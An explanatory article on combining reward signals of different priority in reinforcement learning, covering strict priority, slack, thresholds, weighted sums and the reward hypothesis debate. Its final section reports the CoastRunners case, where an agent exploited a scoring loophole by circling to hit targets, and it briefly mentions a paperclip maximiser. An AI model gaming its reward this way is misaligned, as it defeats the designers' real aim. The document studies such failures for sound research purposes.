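# Combining reward signals of different priority in reinforcement learning

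## Reward signals, returns and kinds of priority

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, acts in an environment and receives a number, the *reward*, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects as much reward as possible. People decide what earns reward, and they nearly always want several things at once. A delivery robot, for example, should reach its destination, keep clear of people and avoid draining its battery. These goals rarely matter equally. It is hard to combine them so that the more important ones keep their priority, partly because "safety comes first" can mean several different things.

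### The basic terms

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some *state* (for example, a robot's position and what it is carrying) and takes an *action*. The agent then receives its reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The new state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. It may specify one action per state or give each action a probability. A run from start to finish is an *episode*.

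The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total of the rewards over an episode. If an episode can go on for ever, this total may grow without limit, so designers multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting therefore affects priorities, since at that setting a penalty 200 steps away counts for about 13 per cent of its nominal size, while a small reward on the next step counts almost in full.

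Two functions describe how good a policy $\pi$ is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. Its companion $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

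Much of the field relies on a theorem that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* for processes with finitely many states and actions. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest $Q(s,a)$ that any policy attains. The theorem states that a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state. An agent that has learned $Q^*$ can therefore act optimally by comparing the values of the actions available in its current state and choosing one with the highest value.

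A policy can have the "largest" return only if returns are single numbers. With several concerns, the reward is a list, $(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_m)$, with one *reward signal* per concern. Most of the single-reward definitions still apply to each signal separately, so each signal has its own return, and $J_i(\pi)$ denotes the expected return of policy $\pi$ on signal $i$ from the start of an episode. If one policy is safer and another delivers more, neither list of expected returns is larger, so the designer has to supply a rule for choosing between them.

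The usual rule combines the reward signals into a *composite reward*, a single number per step that the agent then maximises. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, call the weighted sum the most common way of stating preferences before training. It is attractive because standard algorithms run on it unchanged. They think it a reasonable choice when all the signals come in comparable units such as money, but usually the signals don't. A designer who has to weigh minutes against carbon emissions, for example, needs to know the domain well to choose meaningful weights.

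Composite rewards are common, and they often look like a single score. Roy gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should reach its destination, obey traffic law and avoid obstacles, and a grasping robot, which should move objects without wasting energy or damaging its surroundings. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often reward a correct answer and add smaller *auxiliary rewards* for the right format, a short response or a certain style. The training procedure itself can disturb the balance they chose between these rewards.

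### A robot, a spill and some parcels

Take a warehouse robot that stands in front of a spill, with $k$ parcels on the far side. Crossing the spill costs 1 in the safety signal. Each parcel earns 0.1 in the task signal. Staying out earns 0 in both. Leaving discounting aside and writing safety first, the returns are

- cross: $(-1,\ 0.1k)$
- stay out: $(0,\ 0)$

The spill is the *hazard*, the event that the safety signal is meant to prevent. The designer has said that safety comes first. What should the robot do?

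### Strict priority

Under *strict priority*, no gain on a lower signal justifies any loss on a higher one. Researchers also call this order lexicographic, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letters matter only when the first are the same. Since $-1$ is less than 0, the robot stays out no matter how many parcels it could collect by going in. Parcels matter only when policies are equally safe, so the robot takes whichever of two dry routes has more to collect. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, an early treatment of fixed orders over several criteria, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) thought the method most useful when a problem has several optimal solutions and one wants to choose among them by another criterion.

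The demand is stricter when outcomes are uncertain. Shakerinava and colleagues state it as an axiom, "Safety First". The axiom ranks a gamble with any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however good its other outcomes, below every gamble whose outcomes are all safe. An agent that follows it therefore compares any two options by their probability of staying safe, and considers anything else only if those probabilities are equal.

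Such preferences do not fit on a single scale of utility. Standard expected utility theory assumes *continuity*, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is a thousand parcels delivered by a dry route, B is an idle afternoon, and C is a crossing of the spill, treated as critically unsafe. Continuity then implies that at some probability of ending up in C, trying for A is exactly as good as idling. Under Safety First no such probability exists, because any chance of the spill makes the attempt worse than idling, while without that risk the attempt is better. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers, compared in order, are enough to represent these preferences.

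It is unclear whether anyone really wants such a strict order. With noisy motors and imperfect sensors, two routes will almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the safety signal will almost always decide the route, regardless of the parcels. If every metre of travel adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, a robot that puts safety strictly first will never leave its dock. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that a strict order rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost. Roy adds that each level of the ranking shrinks the set of policies left for the next, so a strict order copes badly with many conflicting signals. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that it suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that these may be less common in practice.

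### Strict priority with slack

The remedy that Wray and colleagues propose is *slack*: a small loss on the higher signal that the designer tolerates before the lower signals count. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define it through a series of ever smaller sets of policies. Start with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies. Find the best safety return that any of them achieves, and keep every policy that falls short of it by at most $\varepsilon_1$. Among the policies that remain, find the best return on the next signal, keep those within $\varepsilon_2$ of it, and so on down the list:

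$$\Pi_i=\Big\{\pi\in\Pi_{i-1}\ :\ \max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{i-1}}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\varepsilon_i\Big\}.$$

The lowest signal needs no slack, because nothing below it could benefit. If every $\varepsilon_i$ is zero, the definition gives strict priority again.

The robot's best possible safety return is 0, so a slack of 0.5 rules out crossing the spill, regardless of the number of parcels. A slack of 1 permits crossing, and the robot then chooses among the permitted options by task return alone, so it crosses even for a single parcel. Slack limits how much safety return the robot can lose but doesn't set how much task return it must gain in exchange. The robot therefore accepts a loss within the slack for a gain of 0.1 as readily as for a gain of 100.

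A slack that looks too small to permit a crossing can still permit one some of the time if the policy chooses at random, because the returns in the formula are averages. A robot that crosses in three episodes out of ten loses only 0.3 on average, so a slack of 0.3 keeps that policy in the set, where it collects more parcels than any other. A designer who does not want this has to restrict the robot to policies that either always cross or never do.

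The slack can apply to a whole episode or to each action, and the choice matters because small losses add up. Wray and colleagues show that an agent that gives up $\eta$ at every step can reduce its return by as much as $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, so they allow only $(1-\gamma)$ times the overall slack per action. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an overall slack of 1 leaves 0.01 for each action. This is a worst-case bound, and Tercan and Prabhu consider slacks chosen this way generally too tight to express what users want.

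The order of priority can differ between states. In Wray and colleagues' example of a semi-autonomous car, when the driver is tired, the first priority is to use roads the car can drive by itself, with no slack. When the driver is alert, the first priority is travel time, perhaps with some slack so that the car can use more of those roads.

### Threshold priority

Slack is relative to the best the agent could do. A *threshold* is a fixed level that the higher-priority signal must reach, after which the agent maximises the lower-priority one. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the difference with a journey. With slack, a traveller asks for a trip at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible one, while with a threshold the traveller says "I need to get there in 30 minutes".

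Formally, one replaces each return $J_i$ except the last with $\min(\tau_i, J_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is its threshold, and compares the resulting lists in strict order of priority. Any return above the threshold, such as extra safety, therefore adds nothing to the comparison. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) applies the same cut-off to $Q$, using $\min(\tau_i, Q_i)$.

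With a threshold of 0 the robot stays out, and with $-0.5$ it also stays out if it may not randomise. With $-1$ both choices meet the threshold, so the robot crosses for one parcel. Slacks of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave the same results, but only because the best safety return in this warehouse is 0.

Suppose instead that the robot starts in a corner where every way out leads through at least one spill. The best it can achieve is $-1$. A slack of 1 lets the robot cross a second spill for the sake of parcels, because $-2$ is within 1 of the best. A threshold of $-1$ does not allow the second crossing. A threshold of 0 can't be reached, so the cut-off never applies. The robot then crosses as few spills as it can, and parcels only break ties.

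That last case also distinguishes threshold priority from a constraint, where the designer asks for the highest task return subject to a minimum safety return. The two select the same policies if that minimum is attainable. Otherwise, the constrained problem has no solution, while threshold priority still ranks the policies that fall short. Skalse and colleagues recommend a strict order for a related reason. A designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing beforehand how much safety the environment allows.

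### A fixed exchange rate

A weighted sum defines the composite reward as $w$ times the safety signal plus the task signal. The weight $w$ is an *exchange rate*, the amount of task reward that makes up for the loss of one unit of safety. Crossing has a composite return of $0.1k - w$ and staying out has 0, so the robot crosses when $k$ exceeds $10w$. At $w = 1$, ten parcels exactly offset the spill, and the robot crosses for eleven or more. At $w = 5$, it crosses only for fifty-one or more. Under strict priority, slack or a threshold, by contrast, the number of parcels does not affect whether crossing is acceptable.

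Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the choice of a path to a target, where the shortest route runs partly through an unsafe region. They write $R$ for risk and $C$ for cost, here the length of the path. Minimising $R$ first and $C$ second gives a path around the region. Minimising $C + \lambda R$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight on risk, gives a shorter path that cuts through part of it. Minimising $C$ subject to $R \le \delta$ can produce either path, depending on $\delta$, and produces the path around the region when $\delta$ is zero.

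A fixed rate suits concerns that really do trade off, such as fuel and tyre wear, where a strict order would be silly. Even when the designer wants strict priority, Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a single-number reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. If the far side of the spill never holds more than 20 parcels, a weight of 2.5 keeps the robot out, and between these two options it behaves as a strictly safe robot would. That result depends on the parcel count as much as on the weight, because with 30 parcels behind the spill the robot crosses at the same weight.

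## What adding, averaging and convex weighting do to an order of priorities

Designers who want a single reward usually add the reward signals, average them, or use *convex weighting*, which means multiplying each signal by a weight and adding the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Each method sets an exchange rate between safety and parcels, even if the designer didn't intend one.

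### The three rules on one map

With 15 parcels behind the warehouse robot's spill, crossing returns $-1$ in safety and $1.5$ in task reward, while staying out returns 0 in both. The sum for crossing is $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$ and the average is 0.25. Both are more than 0, so the robot crosses under either rule. Ten parcels make up for crossing the spill because the penalty is 1 and each parcel adds 0.1 in task reward. Nobody decided on that ratio, and the designer may have picked the two numbers on different days for different reasons.

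With a convex weight $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on the task, crossing scores

$$-w + 1.5\,(1-w) = 1.5 - 2.5w,$$

which is negative only if $w$ exceeds 0.6. The average is the special case $w = 0.5$, so it falls just short. If the spill hides 150 parcels instead of 15, crossing scores $15 - 16w$, and $w$ must exceed 0.9375. A designer who tried $w = 0.7$ on the small map would see the robot stay dry. The same reward on the larger map would train it to drive through the spill.

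| Rule | Score for crossing, 15 parcels | Score for crossing, 150 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 14 |
| Average | 0.25 | 7 |
| Convex, $w = 0.7$ | −0.25 | 3.8 |
| Convex, $w = 0.95$ | −0.875 | −0.2 |

Staying out scores 0 in every case, so the robot crosses wherever the number is positive.

When safety has a convex weight of $w$ and the other reward has $1-w$, the robot's choice depends on the exchange rate between them, $w/(1-w)$. A weight of 0.7 is therefore easy to misread as "safety counts for 70 per cent". Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the rate from 49 to 99. When $w$ is close to 1, even a very small change in it can change the robot's behaviour.

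Because the weights must sum to one, adding a signal with a positive weight reduces the weight on at least one existing signal. Suppose the designer starts with 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on parcels, then adds a battery signal with a weight of 0.2, taken entirely from safety. The rate between safety and parcels falls from 2.33 to 1.67. Ignoring battery use, the robot now crosses for 17 parcels instead of 24. The designer has weakened the safety priority without changing the spill penalty or the reward for parcels. Reducing both old weights in proportion would have kept the rate at 2.33.

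Weights are safer when the designer knows the range of every signal. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes how to train search agents, which are language models that look up documents to answer questions. The reward is the answer's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, plus 0.25 times a measure of retrieval progress, also between 0 and 1. The equivalent convex weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A perfect answer gets a reward of at least 1, so it always ranks above an answer with an F1 of 0, which gets at most 0.25.

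That guarantee does not extend to partly correct answers. An answer that scores 0.6 with no retrieval progress ranks below one that scores 0.4 with full progress, because the bonus raises the second to 0.65. Before settling on a coefficient of 0.25, the researchers applied several coefficients to saved runs and checked how often the bonus reversed the order within 2,617 pairs of answers with unequal F1 scores. A designer can run the same check on any composite reward whose signals were recorded.

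### When averaging is not the same as adding

Averaging a fixed number of signals instead of adding them divides every policy's score by the same number, so the order of the policies doesn't change. An agent that only maximises its return therefore has the same best policies under either rule.

The equivalence fails if the divisor changes from step to step. Some designers average only over the signals that are *active*, meaning those that apply at that moment. Suppose the robot also has a speed signal, which is active while it drives and inactive while it stands and picks up parcels. If the speed signal is 0 on the step across the spill, two signals are active on that step, and averaging turns the penalty of $-1$ into $-0.5$. Each parcel arrives on a step where only the task signal is active, so it keeps its full value of 0.1. With eight parcels, adding gives $-1 + 0.8 = -0.2$ and the robot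 avoids the spill, while averaging over active signals gives $-0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3$ and the robot crosses it.

A signal with a value of 0 has thus halved the penalty for a spill. The robot can exploit this if it can switch on a harmless signal, say by sounding its horn, at the moment it takes a penalty.

Averaging also changes behaviour when the training objective contains a term that the designer does not divide. Many algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy's choices, to keep the agent exploring. Developers of language models often subtract a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Write $H(\pi)$ for the entropy term and $\beta$ for its strength. With $m$ signals,

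$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i(\pi)+\beta H(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{m} J_i(\pi)+m\beta H(\pi)\Big].$$

Averaging the signals while leaving $\beta$ alone therefore has the same effect as adding them and multiplying $\beta$ by $m$.

With five parcels behind the spill in the warehouse, crossing scores $-0.5$ under the sum and $-0.25$ under the average, so both rules favour staying out. For a single decision, the best policy with an entropy bonus picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the robot crosses in about 0.7 per cent of episodes if it adds its signals and about 7.6 per cent if it averages them. Under a KL penalty, the weaker reward from averaging would instead keep the robot closer to its earlier policy, which is good or bad depending on that policy. Designers who switch from a sum to an average should therefore rescale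 $\beta$ too.

### Scale as hidden voting power

Changing a reward's units has the same effect as changing its weight, so a team that changes its units for bookkeeping reasons also changes the robot's priorities. If the logistics team sets the reward at 1 per parcel instead of 0.1, the 15 parcels are worth 15, and the convex weight on safety must exceed 0.9375, as it did for 150 parcels at 0.1 each.

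Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem with the example of a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes for whoever is in the room. Each resident rewards the system with a dial. If one resident habitually gives rewards twice as large as another's, a system that maximises the sum gives that resident's taste twice the influence, which Shelton argued it should not do. Agreeing on a common range would not fully solve this, because two residents with the same preferences may still space their rewards differently within that range, and people who know they are training the system will use the dial strategically.

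Shelton's alternative limits each source's control directly by giving every source of reward the same total vote. Each source can divide its vote among situations, and within each situation among actions, and the policy is the average of the votes. The algorithm searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which no source's return could be raised by a change to its votes alone. Because the algorithm already chooses the best votes for each source, a resident gains nothing by exaggerating.

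Adding rewards can leave one source with nothing even when the rewards are equal. Shelton showed this with a track made of two loops that meet at a junction. One source gives a reward when the agent completes the left loop, and the other when it completes the right. Each loop has a one-way door, so an agent that has gone through must return by way of the junction. If the designer adds the two rewards, circling one loop for ever is optimal. Blending the two sources' preferred policies state by state also works poorly, because the agent keeps turning round near the junction. Under the voting scheme, both sources place most of their vote at the junction, where their preferred actions differ. The agent picks a loop there at random, completes it quickly and then picks again.

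A designer who puts safety first does not want to give every signal an equal vote. But the loops show that a sum does not depend on how the return is divided among the signals, so the composite reward can be at its maximum while one signal receives no return. This also matters when the signals are ranked.

### Why some weight works in a finite problem

A weight of 2.5 was enough to keep the robot out when the spill hid at most 20 parcels. For geometric reasons, some weight likewise reproduces strict priority in any problem with finitely many states and actions, at least for the best policy.

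For a given policy, record what share of its time the agent spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Researchers call this list of shares the *occupancy measure*, written $\nu^\pi(s,a)$. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows how returns follow from it:

$$\nu^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(S_t=s,A_t=a),\qquad (1-\gamma)\,J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

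The return on each signal is thus a fixed linear function of the shares. The shares must be non-negative, and the time an agent spends in a state must match the rate at which it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. These conditions are linear equations and inequalities, and the points that satisfy them form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. Each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. Because returns depend linearly on the shares, the achievable lists of returns also form a polytope, which is a polygon when there are two signals.

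Suppose that polygon is plotted with task return on the horizontal axis and safety return on the vertical axis. Maximising a weighted sum is then equivalent to sliding a line of fixed slope across the polygon until it is about to leave. The line last touches the polygon at a corner, or along a whole edge if the two are parallel. The weight on safety sets the slope, and a heavier weight brings the line closer to horizontal.

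Strict priority selects the highest point of the polygon or, if the top is a flat edge, its right-hand end. The boundary slopes down from that corner. A line closer to horizontal than this sloping edge, when lowered onto the polygon, touches it at the corner, so every sufficiently large weight on safety selects the same policy as strict priority. How large the weight must be depends on the largest task gain and the smallest safety loss on the map.

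The weight on safety may have to be very large. If one route delivers one more parcel than another but adds a one-in-a-million chance of a spill, the robot gives up the parcel only when the weight on safety is more than 100,000 times the weight on the task.

A weighted sum can put the right policy first and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose safety has weight 2.5, the task has weight 1, and there is also a dry route with five parcels. Taking that route without ever slipping returns $(0,\ 0.5)$, which ranks first under both strict priority and the weighted sum. A robot that takes the route but slips into the spill once in a hundred episodes returns $(-0.01,\ 0.5)$ on average. Strict priority ranks it below a robot that never moves, but the weighted sum ranks it above, with 0.475 against 0. Training often stops short of the best policy, and the result then depends on how imperfect policies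 are ranked.

### Curved trade-offs

A robot that can choose any speed has infinitely many actions, and the flat sides can disappear. Suppose that it passes a person and may drive at any extra speed $x$ from 0 to 1. The time it saves is proportional to $x$, and the expected harm grows with the square of $x$, so the returns are $-x^2$ for safety and $x$ for the task. Strict priority demands $x = 0$. With a weight $W$ on safety, the robot maximises $x - Wx^2$, and for any $W$ of at least one half the best choice is

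$$x=\frac{1}{2W}.$$

At $W = 10$ the extra speed is 0.05, and at $W = 1000$ it is 0.0005. No finite weight brings it to 0, because a small enough increase in speed barely reduces safety but saves time in proportion to the increase, so it is always worth making. In the picture of the sliding line, the curve is horizontal at its safest point, so a line with any slope stops slightly to one side of that point.

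In practice this may not matter much. The safety loss is $1/(4W^2)$, so a designer who would tolerate a loss of 0.0025 can set $W = 10$. Coarser controls also help. If the robot's speed settings are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, any weight above 10 holds it at 0. A penalty proportional to $x$ instead of $x^2$ gives $x = 0$ for every weight above 1. A designer who needs the robot to stay exactly at the safe point should therefore check how the penalty behaves for very small violations, since a larger weight cannot make up for a penalty that has zero slope at the safe point.

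### Thresholds and the missing compromise

Thresholds cause a different difficulty. Suppose that the robot can follow one of three policies, with these safety and task returns:

- careful: $(1,\ 0)$
- balanced: $(0.45,\ 0.45)$
- fast: $(0,\ 1)$

The designer wants a safety return of at least 0.4 and, given that, as many parcels as possible. Of the three policies, the balanced one best meets this goal. A convex weight $w$ on safety gives the careful policy a score of $w$, the balanced policy 0.45 and the fast policy $1-w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest score. Raising $w$ past 0.5 switches the robot directly from the fast policy to the careful one.

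In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe such policies as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy beats on one signal without doing worse on another. The balanced policy is in a concave region because it lies on the front but below the straight line that joins the careful and fast policies.

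A robot can fill the dent by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the careful and the fast policy. Its average return is then $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, which beats the balanced policy on both signals. But half of its episodes end with a safety return of 0, well below the threshold, whereas the balanced policy gets 0.45 every time. The coin toss is better if the designer cares about wear on a machine over a year, but worse if each episode involves a different person who might get hurt.

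In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish two aims. An agent can maximise the *expected scalarised return*, which is the average of the scores of individual episodes, or the *scalarised expected return*, which is the score of the average returns. The two are equal for a weighted sum, so designers who have only used weighted sums may never have had to choose between them. With a threshold, the two aims can lead to different policies.

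Even a designer who cares only about averages cannot get the right mixture by choosing a weight. With an average threshold of 0.4, the best plan is to be careful in 40 per cent of episodes and fast in 60 per cent, which returns $(0.4,\ 0.6)$. At $w = 0.5$ every mixture of careful and fast scores 0.5, so the reward does not favour this one. At any other weight the robot is either careful in every episode or fast in every episode.

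Szepesvári proves the point with an even smaller problem. An agent starts on the left or on the right. Moving from left to right earns $+1$ on the main signal and $-1$ on the constrained one, staying on the left earns nothing, and staying on the right earns $+1$ on both. Only the immediate reward counts, and the constrained signal must average at least 0. If the agent starts on the left 80 per cent of the time, its best policy there is to move with probability 0.25. This gives a main return of 0.4, while the best policy without randomness that meets the constraint gives 0.2. If the constrained signal is added to the main one with weight $\lambda$, moving from the left scores $1-\lambda$ and staying there scores 0. The agent therefore always moves when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always stays when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every probability of moving gives the same score.

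Engineers may not want the randomised policy anyway. Szepesvári observes that it is hard to defend a system whose treatment of a customer depends on chance. But he also shows that checking whether any non-random policy meets a given set of thresholds is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem.

### Outcomes that neither reward would choose

Adding or averaging two rewards can also lead an agent to an outcome that neither reward ranks first. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to combine two reward functions that come from different evidence, such as what a person says and what she does, when both may be partly wrong. In one example, an agent must move to one of three states, each described by three features, and stay there. One reward function rewards only the first feature and sends the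 agent to state 2. The other rewards only the second feature and sends it to state 3. Adding or averaging the two sends the agent to state 4, where the third feature is 0, although that feature is 1 in both state 2 and state 3.

This result occurs, for example, when state 2 has features $(1, 0, 1)$, state 3 has $(0, 1, 1)$ and state 4 has $(0.6, 0.6, 0)$. Under each reward alone, state 4 scores 0.6 and the best state scores 1. Under the sum, state 4 scores 1.2 and the other two score 1 each. The geometry is the same as in the warehouse, except that the compromise, state 4, lies above the line between the extremes instead of below it.

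If the third feature stands for "the floor stays dry", testing each reward separately does not show that the combined reward is safe. A designer might train one robot on parcels alone and another on battery use alone, and see that both keep the floor dry. But neither reward includes a term for the floor, so the dry floor was a side effect in both cases.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour on every feature, any convex combination of them leads to that behaviour too. This is because a policy that is best for each reward separately is also best for their weighted total. If the rewards agree on only one of several features, the combination is not guaranteed to preserve the behaviour on that feature.

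Another test, in a small simulated kitchen, used rewards of different sizes. One reward gave 1 for making toast, and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for making cake. Both dishes start with dough, so a cautious agent would make dough and wait to learn which dish people wanted. The agent using the sum of the two rewards made toast every time, because toast had the larger reward.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, combines behaviours instead of rewards. It simulates what an agent would do under each reward, mixes the resulting runs in varying proportions, and infers reward functions that would explain each mixture. An agent that follows any of these inferred rewards has average feature counts between those of the two original behaviours. In the three-state example, such an agent would keep the third feature at 1. They tested the method only in the toy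 kitchen, where it was less affected by unequal rewards than the methods that combine rewards directly. However, the agent sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough, and the method offers no protection if both original behaviours are bad.

### Is a single number enough?

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. In 2004, Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single received number. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, he told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went beyond the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and the abilities that go with it. They did not regard multiple objectives as an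 obstacle, since a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also argued that methods made for special cases such as multiple objectives do not usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations are the problem. No choice of weights selects policies in a concave region of the Pareto front, and no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. They also reverse the argument about generality, because a single reward is just a list with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards does not necessarily handle lists.

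A single reward can handle the example with the dent, because it need not be a weighted sum of the signals. The designer could total each signal separately during the episode and give the robot no reward until the end, when it would receive the task return if safety reached 0.4 and a large penalty otherwise. The balanced policy would then score highest. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that this is possible but list three drawbacks. The agent gets no reward until the episode ends, which slows learning. In a stochastic environment, its best action depends on how much of each signal it has collected so far, so the designer must add those running totals to the state. And because each episode is scored before any averaging, the agent can optimise only the expected scalarised return. They ask why the agent shouldn't learn from the separate totals directly if the designer has to provide them anyway.

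A single reward can enforce a threshold in every episode if the designer is free to choose its form and extend the state, but a weighted sum of the original signals often can't. Silver and colleagues' remark about weighted combinations is true, but it supports only the weighted sum, which is what most designers use.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. They consider preferences over random sequences of experience and prove that a reward on individual steps represents them if and only if five conditions hold. Four are the standard conditions of expected utility theory. One of these is continuity, which strict priority violates, as the idle afternoon and the thousand parcels showed. The other three are:

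- *completeness*: any two options are comparable
- *transitivity*: preferences never run in a circle
- *independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides never reverses a preference

The remaining condition, which concerns time, is that putting the same first step before two alternatives must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. This factor is the discount for that step.

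Thresholds on average returns violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues prove by constructing a preference reversal. The three warehouse policies give another example. With an average safety threshold of 0.4, the designer prefers the 40–60 mixture of careful and fast, $(0.4,\ 0.6)$, to the fast policy, $(0,\ 1)$, which breaks the threshold. Mixing each of them half and half with the careful policy gives $(0.7,\ 0.3)$ and $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. Both meet the threshold, so the designer now prefers the mixture made from the fast policy, because it delivers more parcels.

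Whether this counts against single rewards depends on one's view of the five conditions. Someone who thinks rational goals must satisfy all of them would call strict priorities and average thresholds confused, and would say that a careful designer should replace them with an exchange rate. This view has some merit for continuity, since people who say that safety comes first still accept the risk of driving to work. It is less convincing for thresholds. A regulator who caps a factory's average emissions and leaves the rest to its owner does not seem irrational, and the factory's engineers have to meet the cap whether or not they accept the independence condition.

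Some of the objections concern learning, explanation and safety rather than what a reward can express. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a composite reward must relearn when priorities change, because it has never seen the signals separately. An agent that keeps them apart can learn policies for many possible priorities at once and switch between them. It can also give more useful explanations, for instance that a detour took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. To show how much intelligence a simple reward could produce, Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns $+1$ for each round pebble and, in pursuit of pebbles, learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical powerful system that consumes everything within reach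 to make paperclips.

Other critics doubted that the claim had much content. One, quoted in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called it so vague that it was almost meaningless and complained that Silver and colleagues repeated it instead of offering evidence. A commenter on Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's post thought the same arguments would support the claim that physics is enough. Another commenter was sceptical of the alternative, asking what it offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels.

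An agent with separate signals still needs a rule for choosing between them. In Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley's proposal, the agent combines the signals into a single score using a function the designer supplies, so a badly chosen function will still produce bad priorities. They also concede that learning from several signals generally takes more computation and that its algorithms are less mature. But they report that in their work on avoiding side effects, finding a safe policy for some problems took far more tuning with a single reward than with separate ones.

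## How low-priority rewards lead an agent into a hazard

Designers usually set rewards one event at a time, such as a penalty of 1 for a spill and a reward of 0.1 for a parcel. But agents are trained to maximize return, which also depends on how often a reward arrives, how many signals reward the same action and when the episode ends. Any of these can cancel the apparent ten-to-one priority for safety, even if the hazard is certain and immediate. If the hazard is unlikely or distant, the penalty has even less effect.

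### Small rewards that repeat

Suppose a conveyor belt behind the spill brings a new parcel at every step. The robot loses 1 once, when it crosses, and then collects 0.1 a step for as long as it stays there. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward of $r$ on every step is worth

$$r+\gamma r+\gamma^2 r+\dots=\frac{r}{1-\gamma},$$

so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the parcels are worth 10. The first one arrives a step after the crossing, which brings the total down to 9.9, and the robot still comes out 8.9 ahead.

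The robot's choice depends on settings that seem unrelated to safety. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same parcels are worth only 0.9 at the moment of crossing, and the robot avoids the spill. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 to make the robot plan further ahead also sends it through the spill. Longer episodes have the same effect, since the robot avoids the spill if it has time for only ten parcels but crosses if it has time for a hundred. In the logs, the crossing appears as one violation early in the episode, followed by a long, steady rise in the task return.

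OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to repeat a minor reward in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

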